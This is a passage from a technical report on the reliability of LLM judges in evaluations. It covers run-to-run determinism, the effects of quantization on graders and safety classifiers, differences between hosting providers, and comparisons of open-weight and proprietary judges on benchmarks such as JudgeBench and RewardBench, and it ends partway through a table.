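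Both engines can also make random sampling repeatable. The evaluator attaches a seed to each request, and the same seed gives the same output even at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7. With a fixed seed, Zhang and Yang could have rerun Mistral-Small 3.1 and got the same top proposals both times, but a different seed would have given another list. An evaluator might therefore validate a judge with several seeds and use one fixed seed for the records that others need to reproduce.

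Evaluators who control their own server may not need a special mode. If a server receives the same requests in the same batches, it should return the same results, as Islam's three identical runs suggest. Sending one request at a time is the simplest way to do this, but it wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Customers of a hosted model can control the batches or use a special mode only if the company lets them.

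Thinking Machines Lab points out that batch invariance alone does not make scores agree across different GPUs or software versions. Cooper and colleagues built kernels called ReproFuse to make them agree. The kernels use only arithmetic operations whose results an international standard defines to the last bit, and they fix the order of every sum in the model's linear layers, which do most of the computation. The outputs of these layers were bit-for-bit identical on the A100, L40S and H100. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, only one problem still produced different text on different GPUs, because of an H100 attention kernel that ReproFuse does not replace. The final answer to that problem was still the same.

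Even a mode designed to produce identical results needs checking on the evaluator's own machines. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a post by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that ran the same prompt in two ways at temperature zero with batch invariance on. The two outputs should have matched, and did on other hardware, but the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, even though they meet vLLM's stated requirement.

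## Quantized copies and copies hosted by other companies

Pape and colleagues gave every engine the same 16-bit weights, but many evaluators run a smaller, quantized copy. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which changes the weights themselves. The largest ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for an ordinary desktop GPU. At 4 bits each, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Evaluators can also rent the model from a hosting company, which may have quantized it without telling its customers.

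### Four weights in four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. The software therefore replaces each weight with one of 16 whole numbers and stores a scale that converts those numbers back. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, give the rule that Meta used for a safety classifier small enough to run on a phone:

s = max|w| / 7.5

q = clip(round(w / s), −8, 7)

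restored weight = s × q

Here w is an original weight and s is the scale shared by a group of weights. The clip function replaces any number below −8 with −8 and any number above 7 with 7. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.30, −0.13, 0.05 and −0.01. The largest is 0.30, so the scale is 0.30 / 7.5 = 0.04.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.04 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
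| 0.30 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| −0.13 | −3.25 | −3 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| −0.01 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 |

(In the first row, 7.5 rounds to 8 and the clip function lowers it to 7.)

When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by 0.04. Nobody can recover the original weights from the file, because a weight of 0.27 would also have been stored as 7. If the model multiplies all four weights by an input of 1 and adds the results, it gets 0.20 instead of 0.21. The errors partly cancel here, but the remaining error passes into the next layer.

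One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the first weight were 3.0, the scale would be 0.4 and the other three would all round to 0. Meta limited this error by giving each group of 256 weights its own scale. Smaller groups are more accurate but need more scales, which take up space.

Evaluators who download a quantized judge will meet several names:

| Name | Bits per weight | What it refers to |
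|---|---|---|
| INT8, INT4 | 8, 4 | Evenly spaced whole numbers, as in the example |
| FP8 | 8 | A floating-point format, with finer steps near zero |
| NF4 | 4 | Sixteen unevenly spaced values, closer together near zero, where most weights lie |
| GPTQ, AWQ | Often 4 | Methods that use sample texts to limit the damage from rounding |
| Q8_0, Q4_K, Q2_K | About 8, 4, 2 | File formats for llama.cpp; the K formats also give smaller blocks their own scales |

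Two 4-bit copies of the same judge can therefore contain different weights. The quantization method can affect a copy's answers more than the number of bits does. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applied five methods to Google's Gemma 7B and gave the copies harmful requests. Four methods changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point, but the fifth, SmoothQuant, made 99.8 percent of answers invalid.

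### The same accuracy with different answers

Quantization shifts every logit a little, so verdicts near the threshold can flip in either direction. If about as many verdicts become right as become wrong, the judge's accuracy stays about the same.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much a model's answers can change under quantization while its accuracy stays the same. If a model and its quantized copy each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, they may be right on exactly the same questions, or they may both be right on as few as 20 percent of all questions. In the second case, quantization has changed the answers to 80 percent of the questions from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

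They then made quantized copies of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them multiple-choice tests. Vicuna 7B and its 6-bit copy both scored 52 percent on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, but both got the same question right only 29.4 percent of the time. About 45 percent of the answers had therefore changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But each Winogrande question has two options, so 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and a model that is nearly guessing has few stable answers even before it is quantized.

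The figures for Llama 3.2 3B show a stranger pattern in the other results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions, and kappa here measures how closely the copy and the original match in which questions they got right.

| Version | Perplexity | ARC accuracy | Kappa with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 8.16 | 0.741 | |
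| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 10.23 | 0.628 | 0.659 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 10.50 | 0.620 | 0.658 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K) | 11.44 | 0.604 | 0.623 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 16.95 | 0.542 | 0.545 |

Most of the accuracy loss on ARC appears at 8 bits, and going from 8 to 4 bits adds almost none, even though 4-bit rounding is coarser. Vicuna's ARC accuracy even rose at 8 bits, from 0.594 to 0.699. The originals and the copies probably ran through different scoring setups, in which case the kappas reflect the change of software as well as quantization. Rababah and colleagues also overstate the flip rate in one case. They treat a 68.2 percent overlap in correct answers as a 31.8 percent flip rate, which counts questions that both versions got wrong as flips. The accuracies they publish for that case imply a flip rate of about 15 percent.

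The study therefore proves that equal accuracy can hide flips, but it gives a poor estimate of how many flips 4-bit rounding causes. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs on which one model behaves differently at two precisions, and usually found them. Because the search targeted such inputs, it cannot show how common they are in ordinary use.

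### No detectable loss at four bits, a clear loss at three

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared the effect of quantization with the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Two open models each answered 220 prompts twice at a temperature of 0.7, and their quantized copies answered each prompt once. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every answer from 1 to 7. Before the main run, Kaplan set 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter. The table gives the average change in rating, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

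| Copy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (NF4) | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to +0.04) |
| 3-bit (HQQ) | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |

At 4 bits, any average loss is smaller than 0.3 points for both models. The intervals for single subjects are wider, and Qwen could still have lost up to 0.42 points on Chinese prose. At 3 bits, Qwen lost 0.46 points on English prose and 1.11 on hard problems, while Llama lost 3.11 on programming and got stuck repeating itself in 23 percent of its answers. HQQ doesn't use sample texts when quantizing, but GPTQ and AWQ do, so they might do better at 3 bits.

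Forty of the prompts were hard problems with answers that software could check. Qwen's 4-bit copy got the same result as the original, right or wrong, on 35 of them. When the original answered a second time, it matched its own first result on only 31. Llama's 4-bit copy matched the original on 34, and the original matched itself on 36. Any changes caused by quantization therefore couldn't be distinguished from those caused by random sampling. This is less reassuring for a judge that runs at temperature zero on a stable server, because its verdicts hardly vary from run to run. If its quantized copy gives a different verdict, quantization is probably the cause.

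Kaplan also reports an earlier experiment in which Qwen was about equally confident of the digits and the punctuation marks it wrote. Replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for a punctuation mark. A rubric judge's score is usually a single digit, so a quantized judge could reproduce nearly all of the original's feedback and still differ on the score, the only token the evaluator records.

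Other results at 4 bits are less consistent. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points across five models, although the kinds of mistake changed. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found losses of up to 19.7 percent on multiple-choice medical questions at 4 bits, but very small losses at 8 bits. Neither a model's size nor its medical training predicted the 4-bit loss. Qwen2.5 7B was among the models that lost the least accuracy at 4 bits, yet it had the largest fall in refusals of harmful requests (17.8 percent). A good score on a general benchmark therefore doesn't show that a quantized model still grades well.

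Very low precision can also make a model's output unreadable. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a 4-bit model scored 56.2 percent on a general-knowledge test, close to the 8-bit version's 57.5 percent. A 2-bit version did worse, mainly because more of its answers were invalid. This failure is easy to catch in a judge if the software counts the verdicts it can't read. If the software instead records "safe" whenever it doesn't find the word "unsafe", the reported rate of harmful responses will be too low.

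### Few tests of quantized judges

Kaplan and the other researchers quantized models that wrote answers, but published tests of quantized graders are rare. The main one for a safety classifier is Fedorov and colleagues' comparison of Llama Guard 3-1B with its 4-bit version, which is about one-seventh the size. They report F1, a score that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The table also gives the share of safe texts each version wrongly flagged.

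| Language | F1, 16-bit | F1, 4-bit | Wrongly flagged, 16-bit | Wrongly flagged, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The small version is slightly better in English, but in French it would raise about 60 more false alarms per 1,000 safe texts. According to the paper's introduction, it has better F1 and false-positive rates in five of the eight other languages, but the results show more false alarms in six of those languages and the same number in two.

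Meta also removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, cut its output vocabulary to 20 tokens and trained it to imitate a larger Llama Guard, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantization. Those changes may have caused some of the losses, and the training probably repaired others. Fedorov and colleagues do not report how often the two versions gave the same text the same label, which an evaluator would need to know before swapping one for the other.

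An evaluator can measure how often quantization changes a judge's labels by running the original model once, on a rented GPU if necessary, and having both versions label the same anchor set. If they agree on all of 300 anchors, quantization probably changes fewer than 1 percent of labels on similar texts. The set should include borderline texts, because their labels are the most likely to change. AI companies often leave quantization to volunteers and hosting companies, and copies from different sources can behave differently, so the evaluator should record the exact file and its revision hash as well as the model's name.

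After that check, a stored 4-bit judge may make larger errors than a 16-bit one, but its weights are just as fixed.

### One open model from a dozen hosts

An evaluator who rents an open judge leaves these choices to the host. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. They work for AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ. They also did not measure answer quality. Their list of what can vary is still useful, and includes quantization, the longest prompt a host accepts, the safety filters around the model and how the host reports errors. All of these could affect grading. A host that shortens long prompts might cut off part of the rubric, and a safety filter might block the texts that a safety judge has to read.

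*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the 30 questions of a mathematics contest, 32 times at each host, at high reasoning effort. The table gives the median scores when Willison first wrote and five days later, after some hosts had fixed problems.

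| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which helps explain its score. Azure's less obvious problem was an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. The gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers have the same setting, so a host with this fault could change the grader's behavior without returning an error.

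OpenAI has since published a compatibility test that hosts can run. The repairs also make it harder for evaluators to compare scores over time. Azure's customers got a better model partway through August, and anyone comparing scores from before and after the repair would have had to know about it.

### A million labels

Mathematics problems require long answers, in which small differences can grow. Higton, Tucker and Barrie tested a task closer to a judge's work in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (2026). They had eight open models label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes each one to one of many hosts, and received answers from 33 hosts. They also ran five setups on their own hardware, and collected about a million labels in total.

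When the models ran through the routing service, 26 to 92 percent of sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. The labels never changed when the models ran on the researchers' own machines at temperature zero.

The 26 percent could occur even if two runs rarely disagreed, because 100 identical labels in a row is a strict standard. If every label had a 1.3 percent chance of differing from the sentence's usual one, a sentence would have about a 27 percent chance of getting its usual label 100 times in a row (0.987^100), yet any two runs would disagree on only 2.6 percent of sentences. In practice, some sentences are probably far less stable than others.

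For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts, so staying with one host would not remove it. Batching is one likely cause, and a host may also run the same model on several kinds of machine. Proprietary judges on a single platform vary in the same way. In Ayyagari's tests, the variation reached about 40 percent on close calls. A rented open model is therefore not necessarily more repeatable than a proprietary judge.

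### Testing which model a host is running

Because the original weights are public, a customer can compare a host's output with them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The customer collects a set of completions from the host and another from the original weights, using the same prompts and settings. The test counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, and combines the averages:

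distance = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the host's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to 0. If the completions are 50 tokens long and the averages are 20, 22 and 17, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. To test whether 8 could be due to chance, the software shuffles the completions between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If almost none of the shuffled distances reaches 8, the host is probably not running the original model in the original way.

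In simulations with about 250 completions per set, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change such as quantization, was 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output.

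One of those two was Together.ai, which had mentioned quantization and still passed every test, so a pass does not rule quantization out. (Liang co-founded the company, which did not see the results before publication.) *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same kind of test usually had a power close to 5 percent against quantized copies of smaller models. That is the same as its false alarm rate, so the results in those cases were almost uninformative. Many safety classifiers are also small, so the test may miss quantization in them too.

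A host's copy that fails the test may still grade as well as the original, because the test compares wording, and a judge can word its feedback differently and still give the same score. Evaluators learn more by running the original weights once on an anchor set, then regularly running the host's copy on the same set and comparing the verdicts. Users of a proprietary judge don't have the original weights, so they can compare the judge only with its own past behaviour.

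*Attestable Audits* proposes running the model inside a protected part of the processor that can certify which code it ran. This would give customers stronger proof of a host's claims than statistics can, but the host has to offer it.

### Pinning the host

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reached seven judges through a routing service and describe precautions that other evaluators can copy. By default, such a service sends a request to whichever host is available and silently switches when one fails. A researcher who specifies only the model has, in their words, "pinned a name, not an instrument". They therefore took these steps:

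1. They specified the host as well as the model.
2. They switched off the automatic fallback to other hosts.
3. They recorded which host had answered each request.
4. They discarded answers from any other host, repeated those requests and counted the discards.
5. They noted which hosts did not disclose their quantization.

Higton and colleagues add that researchers should publish the raw responses along with all available metadata. Raw responses let a reader see whether a strange score came from the judge or from the software that extracted it.

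Pinning removes the differences between hosts, but a judge's grades can still vary on a single host. Even with these precautions and a temperature of zero, Chen and colleagues' least consistent judge gave the same item the same grade only 41 percent of the time, while the most consistent always did. Each judge used at least seven different grades, so many of the changes may have been small. An evaluator has to measure how much a pinned judge varies before relying on it.

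### What a renter still controls

Renting affects the five capacities unequally.

| Capacity | An open judge rented through an API |
|---|---|
| Knowing which model graded | Mostly lost. The host gives a name and perhaps a precision, but no revision hash that the customer can check. |
| Keeping the judge available | Mostly kept. If one host drops the model, the customer can use another or run a stored copy. |
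| Reproducing a score | Partly kept. Anyone can run the public weights, but the labels may not match exactly. |
| Inspecting how a score arose | Limited to what the host returns, which may or may not include token probabilities. |
| Modifying the judge | Kept only if the host agrees to run retrained weights. |

Availability is the clearest advantage of an open-weight judge over a proprietary one, but only if the evaluator saved the weights before needing them. Moving to another host also changes the grader, so it calls for a new round of anchors.

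Most of the losses listed in the table come from renting the model as a service. An evaluator can instead rent a bare GPU by the hour, load a stored copy of the judge, and choose the engine and precision. This requires someone who can set up and maintain the software, but it restores the revision hash, the token probabilities and the freedom to retrain. The rental company decides only which chips it offers and for how long.

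## How well open judges grade compared with frontier models

An evaluator who runs a stored open judge on a rented GPU controls almost everything about its verdicts except their quality. The loss in quality compared with a proprietary judge depends mostly on which open judge the evaluator uses. Small open models trained specifically for grading, such as Prometheus, graded much worse than GPT-4 on tasks that differed from their training. By spring 2026, the best large general open models graded better than most proprietary models, but the best proprietary judges still made far fewer mistakes on hard questions.

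### Good on their own tests, poor elsewhere

Developers of the early open judges mostly tested them on data built the same way as the training data, where the judges looked about as good as GPT-4. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four of these judges on each other's tests and on several new ones. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J mainly compare two answers, while the original Prometheus scores one answer at a time. The last column of the table comes from MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, and none of the four judges had trained on those.

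| Judge | Own test | GPT-4 on that test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 84.2% | 48.7% |
| PandaLM 7B | 69.0% | 75.8% | 55.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 53.6% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.864 (correlation) | 0.742 (correlation) | 53.2% |

GPT-4 scored 66.9 percent on MT-Bench. Prometheus beat GPT-4 on the Prometheus test, but only after training on the same kind of labels that the test uses, while GPT-4 was given only a prompt.

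The largest gap appeared on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs combine a correct answer with a wrong one that is more fluent or more detailed. Across its four adversarial sets, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus chose correctly in 17 to 33 percent of pairs and GPT-4 in 64 to 77 percent. All four open judges scored below 50 percent on every set, which is worse than chance. They had probably learned to reward polish, which accompanies quality in most training data. Even on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, Prometheus scored 53 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for GPT-4.

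The judges also followed new instructions poorly. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to ask only about factual accuracy, the results barely changed. On one set of questions, Auto-J scored 58.3 percent with the new prompt and 59.6 percent with its original general one, while GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68 to 41 percent. An evaluator who gives such a judge a new rubric may therefore get scores that reflect the old one.

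Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to training, which they say had turned the judges into "task-specific classifiers" that reproduce the labelling pattern of one dataset. To test this, they trained three models on the same grading data. The first was Vicuna 7B, a general language model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a layer that could only output a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, an older model about one-twentieth the size that cannot hold a conversation.

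On JudgeLM's test, the three judges scored 82.4, 82.2 and 81.3 percent. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with each other but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. The larger model's command of language added almost nothing on these two tests. On Auto-J's test, however, DeBERTa fell far behind, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.

Because the trained judges were reliable on familiar material, Huang and colleagues tried combining them with GPT-4. They used the judge's token probabilities to estimate its confidence and sent the half of the items it was least confident about to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5 percent, close to the 78.9 percent that GPT-4 reached alone at twice the API cost. The combined evaluator still depends on a proprietary model for the more difficult half of the verdicts.

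### Pairs that differ only in correctness

A judge can do well on many tests by noticing length and style. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes this harder. GPT-4o answered difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each, and the test pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The paired answers look alike because the same model wrote both, and their average lengths are 562 tokens for correct answers and 561 for incorrect ones.

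Each judge grades all 350 pairs twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. It gets credit for a pair if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time.

| Judge | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | Open | 34.9% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Open | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 56.9% |
| Skywork critic 70B (trained judge) | Open | 57.4% |
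| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 64.3% |
| Skywork reward model 27B | Open | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Open | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | Proprietary | 80.9% |

A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders for only 25 percent of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe Prometheus 2 as well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Only a judge that guessed once per pair and kept its guess when the order changed would score 50 percent. The smaller Prometheus 2 got 35 percent of pairs right and gave inconsistent verdicts on 52 percent, which leaves about 13 percent for everything else, including pairs it got wrong both times. It often identified the correct answer, but the order of the answers changed its verdict even more often.

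Training still improved Prometheus 2 7B. Mistral 7B, the model it started from, scored about 7 percent, and with one prompt it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts.

Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect the scores. This may partly explain why Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest models available, at grading. Reward models give no written feedback, but a small open model can evidently grade well with suitable training.

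General models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the problems themselves. Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7 percent of the questions and judged 56.9 percent of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6 percent and judged 64.3 percent correctly. For grading questions with a right answer, this favours large open models over small ones that have mainly learned the format of grading.

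The test is unfair to GPT-4o because every pair comes from a question on which it made mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent. So an open model that only matches GPT-4o on the main set, as Llama 3.1 405B does, is probably the weaker judge.

### Large open models in 2026

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges, eight of them open-weight, and their results show how much the gap between open and proprietary judges depends on what is being graded. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The table lists all eight open judges and six of the thirteen proprietary ones. The first three columns of figures are kappas. MT-Bench tests preferences, JudgeBench tests correctness, and RewardBench labels record which answer in each pair its creators chose as better. The last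 column gives the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

| Judge | Weights | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 12.1% |
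| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 15.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 10.5% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.838 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | not measured |
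| Qwen 3 8B | Open | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 25.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 | not measured |

The best open judge is within 0.03 of the best proprietary one on MT-Bench and RewardBench, but the gap is 0.155 on JudgeBench. In raw terms, Kimi K2.5 failed to pick the correct answer in about 14 percent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 4 percent. With 350 pairs, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The two best proprietary judges also changed their verdicts far less often than any open judge when the answers were presented in a different order.

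Proprietary judges have no clear advantage below the top three on JudgeBench, where the open models Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and GPT-oss 120B came fourth, fifth and sixth, ahead of ten proprietary judges. A model's age seems to matter as much as whether it is open. The five open models released since August 2025 all scored at least 0.545, while the three older ones scored below 0.3, about the same as GPT-4o, a proprietary model from 2024.

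Llama 3.3 70B shows the risk of choosing a judge based on one test. It ranked fifth on MT-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.4, but twentieth on JudgeBench. An evaluator could have used it with little loss to predict which of two replies people would prefer, but it would have been one of the worst choices available for checking mathematics or code.

The reasoning settings may also have affected the judges' ranking. To make the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited reasoning in most models that offer it. Their configuration lists no such limit for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, so these two may have reasoned at length while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. In the original JudgeBench results, o3-mini's score rose from 70.6 percent at low reasoning effort to 80.9 percent at high effort. The table therefore does not show how large the gap is when every judge can reason freely, which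 is how many evaluators would run them.

The newest judge in the study came out in March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the latest open models. Open and proprietary models have both improved since then, so the figures are a better guide to the pattern (a small gap on preferences and a larger one on correctness) than to the size of the gaps at the end of the year.

### A three-item win over GPT-5.2

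Some companies say the gap has already closed. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b agreed with human preferences on 62.63 percent of test items, compared with 61.62 percent for GPT-5.2, and cost about one-fifteenth as much. Together AI sells hosting and training for open models, so it had an interest in the result.

On 297 items from RewardBench 2, the trained model got 186 right (62.6%) and GPT-5.2 got 183 (61.6%). Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the one-point difference is no evidence that either judge is better.

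The result also depends on how ties are scored. Each judge graded every pair in both orders, and if it chose a different answer the second time, the result counted as a tie and was scored as a miss. The table gives the counts before any extra training, along with a second calculation that scores each tie as half a point.

| Judge | Right | Wrong | Tied | Ties as misses | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
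| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 172 | 57 | 68 | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 149 | 54 | 94 | 50.2% | 66.0% |

If ties earn half a point, GPT-5.2 moves from second to first, because it chose the wrong answer less often than any other judge. That lead could also be due to chance. GPT-5.2 might suit an evaluator who would send ties to a human reader better than one who needs a verdict on every pair.

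After training, gpt-oss-120b gained 14 items, while Qwen3 235B fell from 186 to 182. Together AI used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in a pair and less likely to write the rejected one. The pairs contained chatbot answers without verdicts about them, so the models were trained to write good answers, and any improvement in judging was a side effect.

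The 5,407 training pairs came from other items in the same benchmark. Given Huang and colleagues' findings, a buyer should want to see the trained judge's results on a different benchmark before relying on the gain.

The average also combines very different tasks. The four untrained judges averaged 85 percent accuracy on factual errors, 77 percent on mathematics, 33 percent on following precise instructions and 10 percent on "focus" (the quality and relevance of an answer). An overall score near 60 is therefore of little use to an evaluator who checks facts.

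The experiment does show that in February 2026, Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model with no extra training, did about as well on this test as GPT-5.2, then a leading proprietary model. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with stronger models.

### Swapping the judge in an existing benchmark

In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested whether an open judge could replace a proprietary one on a benchmark of eleven professional tasks, such as summarising a court case or writing a clinical note. They considered an open judge for the usual reasons of cost, privacy and protection from unannounced model updates.

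The method divides grading into small steps. Experts first wrote or checked a list of what a good document must contain. For a case summary, the list includes the remedy the plaintiff sought. A model then extracts the passage on each item from the chatbot's document, and the judge compares it with the matching passage from a human-written document. If the human-written document says that the plaintiff sought damages and a court order, and the chatbot mentions only damages, the judge should mark the item as incomplete.

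GPT-4o was the official judge. Ruan and colleagues gave its job to open models and measured how closely their scores followed GPT-4o's.

| Open judge | Average correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Majority vote of the three smaller models | 0.82 |

Agreement was weakest on the two legal tasks, which were also among the hardest for the chatbots. Ruan and colleagues recommend a larger judge for such tasks. Voting helped the small models, but they still performed worse than the large one.

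These correlations measure how closely an open judge's scores track GPT-4o's, so a judge that avoided one of GPT-4o's mistakes would score lower. They also would not show whether a judge was harsher or more lenient overall, as in the shifts Sunkavalli found. A team that replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 72B could therefore probably keep its ranking of chatbots but would have to rescore old results.

Benchmark designers can also make the judge's job easier by writing tasks with objective, unambiguous answers. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this in testing how well AI agents use 552 real software tools. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer, and returns 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 if they do not. For facts that change, such as flight schedules, a script looks up the current answer. If a task asks for two text files with certain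 contents, another script checks the files, so no judge is needed.

A judge that is given the correct answer does not have to solve the problem, so the problem-solving skill that separates frontier judges from open ones on JudgeBench matters much less. A modest open judge may then be good enough. This is not possible for open-ended work such as a research proposal, which has no single correct answer to give the judge.

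### Steady judges that miss a change in meaning

All these comparisons measure how often a judge agrees with a fixed set of labels. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that agreement is possible without understanding the texts. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors matched 67 percent of the human votes on MT-Bench and 62 percent of the labels on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer matches the label 60 percent of the time.

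The judges in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with people more often than this on MT-Bench, but part of that agreement may come from the same surface features. This could help explain why strong and weak judges score so similarly there. JudgeBench controls for length and separates them much more clearly.

Chen and colleagues then tested directly whether judges detect a change in meaning. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers edited claims in ways that should change the verdict and in ways that should not, and three people checked the edits. The example sentences below are invented, but the percentages are averages across the study's seven judges.

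| Edit | Example | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60. | | |
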